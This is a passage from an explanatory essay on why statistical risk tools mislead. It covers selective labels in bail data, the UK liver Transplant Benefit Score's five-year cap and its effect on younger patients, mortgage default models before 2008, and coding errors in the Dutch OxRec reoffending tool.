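The AUC alone therefore cannot show whether a model helps. Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any model that changes outcomes loses its calibration. If a model stays calibrated after the hospital starts using it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes did not affect outcomes. Good calibration both before and after deployment therefore means here that the model was useless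 for choosing treatment, although such a result is usually reassuring.

The direction of the error does help, because the model predicts survival under the old policy, so survival below the prediction suggests harm and survival above it suggests benefit. But outside a simple example, a new drug or a sicker group of patients could also cause a gap between predicted and actual survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

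They also suggest that a low AUC like the one in Wong's 2021 study could be a sign of success. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. This probably explains little of the Michigan result. For the model to have detected 60% of cases, its alerts would have had to prevent about 40% of the sepsis cases that would otherwise have occurred.

The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. They do not show that the score has harmed anyone.

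Retraining the model, the usual response to lost calibration, would hide the damage in the radiotherapy case. A model fitted to the new records would predict 20% survival for fast tumours and be perfectly calibrated. The new records would include no patients with fast tumours who had received radiotherapy, so they would contain no evidence that it had helped such patients.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

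Courts and lenders observe outcomes only for some of the people they make decisions about, a problem called selective labels. A lender sees repayment only from applicants it approved, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalize the problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded features, and D = 1 a decision that allows the outcome to be observed. A tool trained on the observed cases estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), but its users want P(Y | X).

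The two quantities differ when the decision-maker knew something that the data leave out. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 fail to appear. She detains the other 40 because they told her in court that they had nowhere to live, which nobody recorded. If she had released them too, 16 of them would have failed to appear, making the rate for the whole group 22%. But the data contain only the 6 failures among the 60 people she released.

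Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compare five ways of handling the people whom judges detained. Applied to the invented group, they give these results:

| What the builders do with the 40 detained people | What they have to assume | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | All 40 would have appeared if released | 6% |
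| Label them all as failures | None of the 40 would have appeared | 46% |
| Leave them out | The judge detained people at random | 10% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data contain every relevant reason for the judge's decisions, and everyone had some chance of release | 10% |
| Copy outcomes from the most similar released people | People who look alike on paper behave alike | 10% |

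None of these gives 22%. The bottom three agree only because none of them can use what the judge heard in court.

Steging and Zbiegień tested all five methods on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania courts between 2016 and 2020. About 3.8% of the defendants failed to appear, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, because they were in jail. The researchers treated the outcome as unknown for this group and several others, including people who could not pay the bail a judge had set. They then trained three kinds of model with each method.

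The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. As in the invented group, giving extra weight to some released people made almost no difference compared with leaving the detained people out. Accuracy scores could not be used to choose the best method, because every combination scored between about 10 and 11 on released defendants, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and the models could not be tested on detained defendants. Steging and Zbiegień built these models for research, so the models affected no defendant. A court that used one would rely on an assumption that a defendant could hardly challenge, because he cannot prove that he would have come to court.

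Giving released people extra weight also fails when judges never release a certain kind of defendant. If judges release one in four people of some type, each released person can count as four, but if they release none, there is nobody to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If a tool is trained only on released people, its prediction for such a defendant would rest on cases unlike his.

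Their remedy is to trust human decision-makers where they nearly always agree. They first predict the human decision, and if the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, they use the experts' judgment as the label. They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn more about a family only if they decide to investigate. The method made little difference to accuracy on the real data, because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to screen out. In a partly simulated version with many such calls, it corrected serious errors. It assumes that experts who agree are right, so it would also copy any prejudice they all shared.

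Differences in leniency between judges can also help. If a lenient judge and a strict one receive similar cases, researchers can use the lenient judge's records to learn what happens to some of the people the strict judge would have detained. A study of bail in New York City used this approach. It works only if the cases are similar, and it provides no information about people whom even the most lenient judge detains.

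Medical researchers often face selective records too. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model may be accurate for patients like those doctors already choose to treat, but misleading for others.

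Lenders have better options. They can look at how rejected applicants handle other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, though this fails for people whom every lender refuses. A lender can also randomly approve some of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. With the invented figures from the loan example (a $1,500 profit on a repaid loan and an $8,500 loss on a default), 100 such loans with a true default risk of 20% would cost the lender 20 × $8,500 − 80 × $1,500 = $50,000. In return, it would learn the real default rate of people whose risk it had only guessed. If a court released defendants at random, its mistakes would harm victims, so bail tools will probably go on relying on assumptions about the people whom judges detain.

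## Goals the objective leaves out

A tool with good inputs, an accurate label and outcomes for everyone it scores can still lead to bad decisions if it has an omitted payoff, meaning a goal or harm that its objective leaves out. Critics have accused Britain's system for allocating donated livers of this fault since before it began. The problem takes another form in bail decisions, where a tool that predicts only missed court dates may look better than a judge who was also trying to prevent violence.

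### How the liver score works

Until 2018, regional schemes in the UK gave livers mainly to the sickest patients, measuring severity with UKELD, a formula based on a few blood markers. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a national scheme with a new score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's two aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

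The Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. It uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, the patient with the next-highest score gets it if she declines, and doctors cannot override this order.

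Let S₁(t) be the predicted chance that a patient is alive after t years with the liver, and S₀(t) the chance without it. The expected time a patient lives within a period is the area under the survival curve, so the score is

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Both integrals stop at five years and the result is in days, so no patient can score more than about 1,826, however long a transplant would extend her life.

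Two hypothetical patients show what the cut-off does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone knows exactly how long each will live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Actual gain | 27 | 11 |
| Years counted without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years counted with a transplant | 5 | 5 |
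| Gain counted by the score | 2 | 4 |

The transplant would add 16 more years to the younger patient's life than to the older patient's, but the older patient's score is twice as high. The cut-off excludes 25 of the 30 years the younger patient would live with a new liver, and only 7 of the older patient's 12.

About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so Narayanan and colleagues calculate that the first integral is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. Because it varies so little, the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. This measures need, although the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would also consider benefit.

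A slightly longer time limit would not necessarily change the order. With a ten-year limit, the younger patient in the example would score 7 and the older one 9. The younger patient scores higher only when the limit exceeds 14 years.

There is also a good reason to treat the older patient first. Without a transplant he will die within a year, while she has three years in which another liver may become available. If she gets a later liver, both survive. The score, capped or uncapped, compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, so it leaves out this possibility. But if urgent older patients keep joining the list, the younger patient may have to wait until she is close to death herself.

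### The effect on younger patients

Attia and colleagues (2024) measured the age gap in a study that seven patient groups quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They calculated the scores that 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh would receive, using the patients' records and representative synthetic data for the remaining inputs. All the patients had liver disease severe enough for the UK waiting list.

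| Median for each group | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the UKELD measure and two others used abroad, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Their scores overlapped little, with three-quarters of the younger patients below 1,095 and three-quarters of the older ones above 1,116. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease.

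The cut-off explains only part of these figures. It removes the younger patient's advantage by giving her the same score as an older patient if both would die in a year without a transplant. She scores lower when the two are equally ill by UKELD, because the model predicts that she will live more than three times as long as the older patient without a transplant.

That prediction may be right, since younger bodies may cope better with the same damage. Narayanan and colleagues accept it, but Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. One possible bias resembles the problem of selective labels. Patients leave the waiting-list records when they receive a liver, so if doctors used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the records would make waiting look safer for young patients than it was. A longer cut-off would not correct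 this error.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the designers during the official consultation that counting only five years understated what younger patients would gain, and that long waits could deprive them of careers and families. The designers had chosen five years because those data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect. They note that a 2024 paper by the score's developers mentions the five-year cut-off as a limitation but not that it disadvantages the young.

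The issue reached the public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue, and health service staff repeatedly told her she would not understand it. A web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, an Edinburgh surgeon, let her see how her age affected the score. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Judging by Attia and colleagues' figures, this was a slight overstatement.

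These accounts are strong evidence that the score moved livers away from younger patients. They do not show how many younger patients died or became too ill for surgery as a result, and a fair count would also include the older patients who lived.

### The error for patients with cancer

Patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver under the score in its first three years, not counting a suspension during the pandemic. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it.

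The designers had built the two groups' models from separate data sources. Perhaps the cancer patients in the records were younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could then fit its own patients reasonably well, but their scores could not be meaningfully compared. Like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, this was a prediction error that a doctor would have recognised at once. It was harder to find because no single coefficient was visibly wrong, so someone had to enter the same patient twice, with and without cancer, and compare the results.

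On October 4, 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score, which addressed the cancer problem but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 it removed one input, whether a patient was in hospital, from the models for patients without cancer. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 change had worked.

Supporters of the score dispute part of this criticism. According to a reader's comment published with Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. This is a reason to give some cancer patients lower priority, but it does not justify a model in which cancer itself lengthens life. In a second reply cited in the same comment, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the severity score the critics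 preferred, also has difficulties with cancer.

### Years of illness that count in full

The score counts every day alive as equally good. If a patient can survive three years on the list without a transplant, the formula subtracts those years from her benefit even if she is too ill to work, so patients who can survive longer with a miserable illness get lower scores.

The patient groups' statement describes several people's experiences of waiting for a transplant. One person received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, and by the second year could do little but sleep on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide in case life on the waiting list got any worse.

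The scheme keeps a separate "variant syndrome" list for people whose main problem is something other than a high risk of death, such as unbearable itching. When it offers livers to named adults, it sends a random 10% to this list instead of ranking everyone by the score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), the scheme sent 491 of 4,910 livers to this group, which made up about 8% of adults registering for a non-emergency transplant. A fixed share lets a scheme serve a second goal without quantifying suffering. But someone whose illness causes both misery and a moderate risk of death may still be on the main list, where only the risk counts.

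### Whether the scheme saved lives

The best argument for the score is that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018. Attia and colleagues themselves note this, and add that death rates became more equal across age groups. If older patients used to die more often while waiting, part of the apparent favouritism towards them corrected an earlier disadvantage.

The ninety-month review shows more mixed results over longer periods. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% afterwards. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

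It is hard to know how much of any improvement came from the score. Britain began sharing livers nationally on the day it introduced the score, and the pandemic disrupted several of the later years. The scheme also covers only livers from donors whose brains had stopped working, while hospitals still choose their own recipients for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gains came from national sharing and better measurement of need, since the benefit half of the calculation has so little effect.

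The review also contains evidence that the scheme changed who received livers. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, close to the earlier median of 55. But the age mix of people who received the livers covered by the scheme changed by more than chance would explain.

An official committee has now recommended replacing the score's basic logic. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes a draft report in which the committee proposed ranking patients by need, with measures of quality of life alongside the risk of death. The calculation would no longer use unadjusted age, and patients could appeal. PSC Support, which represents people with a liver disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed the proposals but complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

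The committee's proposal largely gives up the goal of maximising years of life, although most objections to the existing score were that it failed to do this. Under a score based on need, the 30-year-old and the 65-year-old would tie if they were equally ill, even though the younger one stood to gain far more years.

By the end of 2025 the review was complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-authored the 2024 study of the age gap. The bulletin gave no date for a new score, and the five-year calculation was still in use.

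### What a bail judge may be trying to do

In the liver scheme, the designers had published their goals, so critics could compare the score with those goals. A judge's goals are harder to establish. Suppose one defendant accused of shoplifting has a 30% chance of missing court, and another accused of beating his partner has a 10% chance. A tool that predicts only missed court dates would release the man accused of beating his partner before the accused shoplifter. If a judge releases the accused shoplifter first, a researcher who counts missed dates will record her decision as a mistake, although she may have been protecting the partner.

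Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues called this omitted-payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) and tried to test for it. They used about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. Their model predicted failure to appear, because New York law at the time allowed judges to consider only that risk. The model used the defendant's criminal record, current charge and age, but not race.

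The judges seemed to make serious errors. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

The researchers couldn't observe whether people who stayed in jail would have missed court if released. To compare the model with judges anyway, they used differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 830, of whom 125 miss court. The strict judge releases 730, of whom 105 miss court.

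The researchers can start with the 830 people the lenient judge released and simulate jailing the 100 the model ranks as riskiest. If 45 of those 100 missed court, then 80 of the remaining 730 did. This simulation releases as many people as the strict judge did, with 25 fewer missed court dates, and uses only observed outcomes.

For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the model had made every decision. They filled in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, including those whom even lenient judges jailed, using similar defendants who had been released. They estimated that the model could cut what they call crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Since the model's target was failure to appear, these widely quoted "crime" figures mostly describe missed court dates.

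### Testing for other goals

The researchers then asked whether judges might be accepting more missed court dates in pursuit of another goal, such as preventing violence. If so, replacing them with the model should have increased violent crime. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime. People likely to miss court were also more likely to be arrested for other offenses, so using the model to reduce missed court dates also reduced crime.

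Judges might also be trying to limit racial disparities in jail. The researchers tested this by constraining the model, for example to release the same share of each racial group. The estimated reduction in crime was still about 23%, so concern for racial balance cannot explain much of the gap between the judges and the model.

These are good tests of the goals they cover because New York's records include later arrests and race. But a judge who releases a high-risk woman because she is the only parent of three children is acting on a goal that the records do not cover, and the study could not check whether many decisions were made for such reasons.

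In a later study, Ashesh Rambachan looked for patterns of decisions that no consistent set of goals could explain, rather than testing one goal at a time. He assumed limits on which facts about a defendant those goals could depend on. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported. This makes it harder to defend every disagreement with a model as a difference in values. But the conclusion depends on the assumed limits, and a reader who thinks judges may properly consider more facts will find fewer mistakes.

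Judges may also have goals that the public would not want a tool to adopt. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright explains that a judge who frees someone later arrested for violence takes less of the blame if a tool had recommended release. A judge who jails a harmless person usually attracts no attention. Judges do care about avoiding blame, but a tool's objective is better without that goal.

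### The costs of detention

A score for flight or rearrest covers only what may go wrong if a court releases someone. It omits the effects of detention on that person. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, estimated these effects in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, again using differences in leniency between judges.

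For defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, release lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer pleaded guilty. A person in jail has a strong reason to accept a plea that will get him out sooner, even if he has a good defence. Release also raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 percentage points.

Detention had no net effect on future crime. It prevented offences while the case was pending, but detained defendants committed more afterwards, which roughly cancelled the gain. A tool whose label ends with the trial counts the prevented offences but, like the liver score, leaves out what happens later.

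Adding these costs can change decisions without changing any risk estimates. Suppose a missed court date costs the public $5,000 and detaining someone costs $1,000. A court that counts only these two amounts should detain anyone whose risk of missing court is above 20%, because 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000. If detention also costs each defendant $1,000 in lost earnings, counting that loss raises the threshold to 40%.

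A single new threshold is not enough when the missing cost differs between people. If a man with a steady job would lose $1,000 and an unemployed man $200, their thresholds would be 40% and 24%. A court that minimised total cost would release the employed man at a risk of 35% and jail the unemployed man at 30%. Many people would find this unjust, and it would mostly favour defendants who were already better off. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by holding the number of people in jail constant, but that treats every detention as equally costly.

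### Why goals go missing

Designers sometimes leave out a goal because they did not think of it. A team that builds a bail score from records of released defendants has no particular reason to think about lost jobs, since its data start after the decision to release. This kind of omission is the easiest to repair, and people affected by the tool often notice it. The patient group in 2015 did not need statistical training to see how a five-year limit would affect young adults. The liver scheme also shows that such warnings do little good unless someone has a duty to answer them.

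Other goals are known but left out because nobody has measured them. This was the original reason for the five-year limit. Quality of life was also left out because the official committee found no well-tested measure suited to liver patients. Designers can still use a rough estimate in such cases. Survival beyond five years was uncertain in 2015, but counting it as zero was also an estimate, and a bad one for a 30-year-old. In 2025 the patient groups pointed out that longer records now existed, so a lack of data no longer justified the limit.

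Collecting data does not help when people disagree about the goal itself. The liver specialist who spoke to the Financial Times said patients found the score especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease, while older people more often develop it through habits such as drinking. Others would strongly object if a committee deducted points for drinking. Adjusting years of life for their quality would help patients with unbearable itching, but can also push disabled people down the list. Narayanan and colleagues argue that a formula makes it easy to avoid such disagreements, because a committee can agree on a calculation without agreeing on the values behind it. They would accept a scheme that maximises years of life if the public had chosen it.

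An omission can have more than one of these causes. Designers may lack the data to include a goal and also find that convenient, if including it would mean arguing publicly about how much weight to give a young person's life. One test is to ask what they would do if they had perfect data. If they would add the goal immediately, the obstacle was measurement, but if they would start arguing about its weight, someone has to settle that argument, and statisticians have no special authority to do so.

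NHS Blood and Transplant recently settled one such argument, over who gets priority for donor hearts. Under its old rules, adults came before children for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and children waited five times as long. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that, after pressure from doctors and families, the agency announced on December 2, 2026 that children would receive much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Some adults will presumably wait longer as a result, but they can see the rule that sets their priority.

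## Conditions that change after the tool is built

The liver score had its five-year limit from the start, but other omissions cause trouble only later. If a factor never changed in the builders' data, leaving it out does no harm until it changes. This kind of distribution shift helps explain why models of US mortgage defaults failed before the 2008 financial crisis. It also weakened a Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, although that tool's best-known fault was a coding error.

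### A factor that never varied

Suppose default risk y depends on income x and on the unemployment rate z:

y = α + βx + γz + error

The lender's file comes from years when unemployment was always 4%. A model that uses only income estimates the slope β correctly, and its constant includes the effect of unemployment, becoming α + 4γ. There is no omitted-variable bias, because unemployment does not vary with income in the file (δ = 0). The model also does well on held-back cases, since they come from the same years.

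If unemployment later rises to 8%, and each point adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of default, every forecast is 6 points too low. An applicant with a score of 12% has a true risk of 18%, so a lender using the 15% cut-off from the loan example accepts her and loses money on average. The AUC may barely change, because the ranking of applicants is the same. A calibration check on new loans would show the error.

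A column for unemployment would not have helped, because it would have held the same number in every row, and no training method can learn the effect of something that does not vary. Builders would need data from times or places where unemployment was different.

### Subprime mortgages before 2008

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. US lenders sold a growing share of these loans to investors (a practice called securitisation), from about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors and rating agencies judged the loans with statistical models that used recorded facts, such as the borrower's FICO credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value (the loan-to-value ratio).

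Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argued that selling loans changed what information lenders collected. A loan officer can learn things that no form records, for instance that an applicant may soon lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information, as opposed to hard information, which an outsider can verify. Collecting soft information takes time, but it is worthwhile for a lender that keeps its loans, because it helps the lender avoid bad ones. Investors cannot check soft information, so they pay the same price for any two loans with the same hard information, and a lender that plans to sell has little reason to make checks such as phoning the applicant's employer.

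In an invented example, 1,000 applicants look alike on paper, but 100 of them are about to lose their jobs. Half of those 100 would default, compared with 10% of the other 900. While loan officers phone employers, they find out about the job losses and reject the 100, so 90 of the 900 borrowers default, or 10%. Once the officers stop phoning, all 1,000 applicants get loans and 140 default, or 14%. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 10%. As with unemployment, adding a column for expected job loss to the earlier data would not have helped, because every borrower would have had the same entry.

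The theory also predicts that a model's errors will be largest for applicants with low FICO scores, high loan-to-value ratios and few documents, because soft information matters most when paperwork leaves an applicant's prospects in doubt.

### The size of the error

The three economists tested this on subprime loans that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. They looked first at interest rates. In 1997, FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates, so loan officers' private knowledge could have explained much of the rest. By 2006, the two measures explained almost 50%. Rates for borrowers with the same FICO score also became more alike, especially at low scores.

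They then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Its features were the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment and whether the borrower had fully documented her income and assets. On average, the model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model predicted only about 6%. The average error was 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans.

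The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, as the theory predicted. From 2003 they were also larger for borrowers who provided few documents than for those who provided full documentation, although the two groups mostly bought homes in the same areas and so faced similar house prices and job markets. As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using only earlier loans. The average error was close to zero, so the model did not fail merely because it was predicting a new year.

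One coefficient in the fitted model resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. Among borrowers with few documents, it slightly lowered the predicted risk for those who borrowed a larger share of the home's value. The economists suggest that lenders may have checked these borrowers more carefully in other ways. If so, a model that kept this coefficient was still lowering its risk estimates on the basis of checks that lenders had stopped making.

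### House prices and other explanations

Falling house prices cannot explain the errors on loans issued up to 2004, because national prices were still higher two years after those loans than when lenders made them. They could explain the errors on the 2005 and 2006 loans, since a borrower who cannot pay may be able to sell a house that has gained value, but not one worth less than the loan. For those loans, the economists refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added each state's actual change in house prices over the two years after the loan, which lenders could not have known when they made it.

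| Model | Average error, 2005 loans | Average error, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

About half of the refitted model's error remained after the adjustment for house prices, though house prices may still account for some of it. National prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so the model's data on house prices came almost entirely from periods when they were rising and provided little evidence of what a fall would do.

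The economists considered two more explanations. Securitisation gave lenders cheaper funding, so they may have knowingly accepted riskier borrowers. But they would then have charged those borrowers more, and rates at a given FICO score would have spread out, whereas they actually became more alike. Borrowers may also have inflated their FICO scores before applying. Scores should then have dropped soon after the loan, mostly among people with low scores, but such drops were more common among people with high scores.

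Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raised a stronger challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* Using data on millions of mortgages of all kinds, issued between 2004 and 2016, they found that default models also became inaccurate after 2008, when the market for these privately securitised loans had collapsed. Both logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, failed. They argue that this happened because a credit score or a loan-to-value ratio only stands in for the later events that trigger default, and the link between these measures and those events changes from year to year. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests.

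A mortgage model can therefore fail without securitisation. Securitisation may still have caused much of the failure before 2008, because a general change in the economy does not easily explain why errors grew while house prices were rising, or why they were larger for borrowers who provided few documents than for others in the same areas. In both accounts, the model omits a background condition that it relies on.

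The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), puts more weight on lenders' incentive to make loans that scored well on the reported facts, regardless of what the unreported facts suggested. By relying on the reported facts, investors thus helped make them less reliable.

Subprime defaults did great harm, but nobody has established how much of it the models caused. The economists built their model after the defaults, in the style of a rating agency's, and no one had used it to make loans. The agencies' own models seem to have had a similar fault. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. By then, an index tied to top-rated subprime securities was already falling, and it lost about 45% in eight months.

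### OxRec's Swedish weights

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 it has used OxRec, a tool from the University of Oxford, to estimate how likely each person is to reoffend within one or two years. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security investigated the tool in 2025 and published its findings in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). The Inspectorate concluded that the service had never used OxRec correctly. Some of the faults come from omissions and distribution shift, and others come from programming mistakes, which need different remedies.

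OxRec adds up weights for 13 features, such as age, previous violence, work and drug misuse, and converts the total into a probability. The developers derived the weights from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applies them to prisoners, people with other sentences and unconvicted suspects. It used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

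Before the launch, the service had the developers test OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. These people used more drugs than the Swedish prisoners and had committed more violent offences, yet they reoffended less. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were much too high. The developers then scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor. This corrected the average predicted risk but could not improve the ranking, which still depended on the Swedish weights.

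The features had also changed meaning. In the Swedish data, a person counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for children. The definitions differ for 11 of the 13 features, so many of the weights now apply to something slightly different from what the developers measured.

Two features from the original tool are missing. The Dutch test data had no information on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the software treats everyone as if they did not have it. The Inspectorate points out that this makes the estimates too low for people who have such an illness. The service left out migration background on purpose, to avoid discrimination, and gives every person 30.75% of its weight because that share of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. In both cases, the developers could have refitted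 the other weights without the missing feature but did not.

OxRec still uses income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, which the Inspectorate considers likely proxies for ethnicity. The Dutch human rights institute accepts such features only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve a tool's predictions. The probation service had never tested whether these two did, and had described the neighbourhood score's effect as minimal.

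### The swapped formulas

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the service's software had swapped them since 2018. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for other people. It was a coding error rather than an omission, because the software had data on whether someone was a prisoner but applied the wrong formula, much as the Arkansas software mishandled cerebral palsy. The programmers had also entered a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending, so those estimates were too low for people who misused drugs.

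A third error cancelled the first for some people. The software classed anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, but because of the swap, these people still got the prisoners' formula. Someone who fixed the swap without noticing the third error would have started giving them the wrong formula.

To estimate the effect, the Inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million, through both the version of OxRec its developers intended and the version the service had programmed. It then compared the resulting risk categories (low, medium or high).

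| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounded the 21% for general reoffending up to "approximately a quarter" of recommendations and the number of uses to 44,000 a year. The simulation does not support multiplying the two to get around 10,000 wrong categories a year, because it gave rare combinations of answers, such as an elderly woman with a long violent record, the same weight as common ones. The share of wrong categories among real people could be higher or lower.

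The 21% also combines the effects of the coding errors and the two missing features, so it does not show how much each contributed. It leaves out the effect of the Swedish weights because the "correct" version in the simulation used them too, so a tool could match that version exactly and still predict poorly for Dutch people.

### The suspension

The Inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service fixed the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until February 12, 2026, the day the report came out. The justice ministry explained in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that staff would still assess the risk of reoffending, but without the tool, and would check each other's work. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and making the other improvements.

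In March, State Secretary Van Bruggen, the responsible minister, answered written questions from two members of parliament. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Van Bruggen defended the delay by saying that a safe pause had required new working arrangements. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Van Bruggen accepted that ignoring factors such as income could make the estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove a feature only if it led to unjustified discrimination. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

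No one knows whether the errors harmed anyone. Van Bruggen knew of no case where an algorithm had demonstrably led to a heavier punishment. The head of the probation service, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that people had left prison too early or served longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the errors did no harm, because nobody has looked for such cases systematically. The service's training material had told staff that their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin flip, and the Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned OxRec's estimates.

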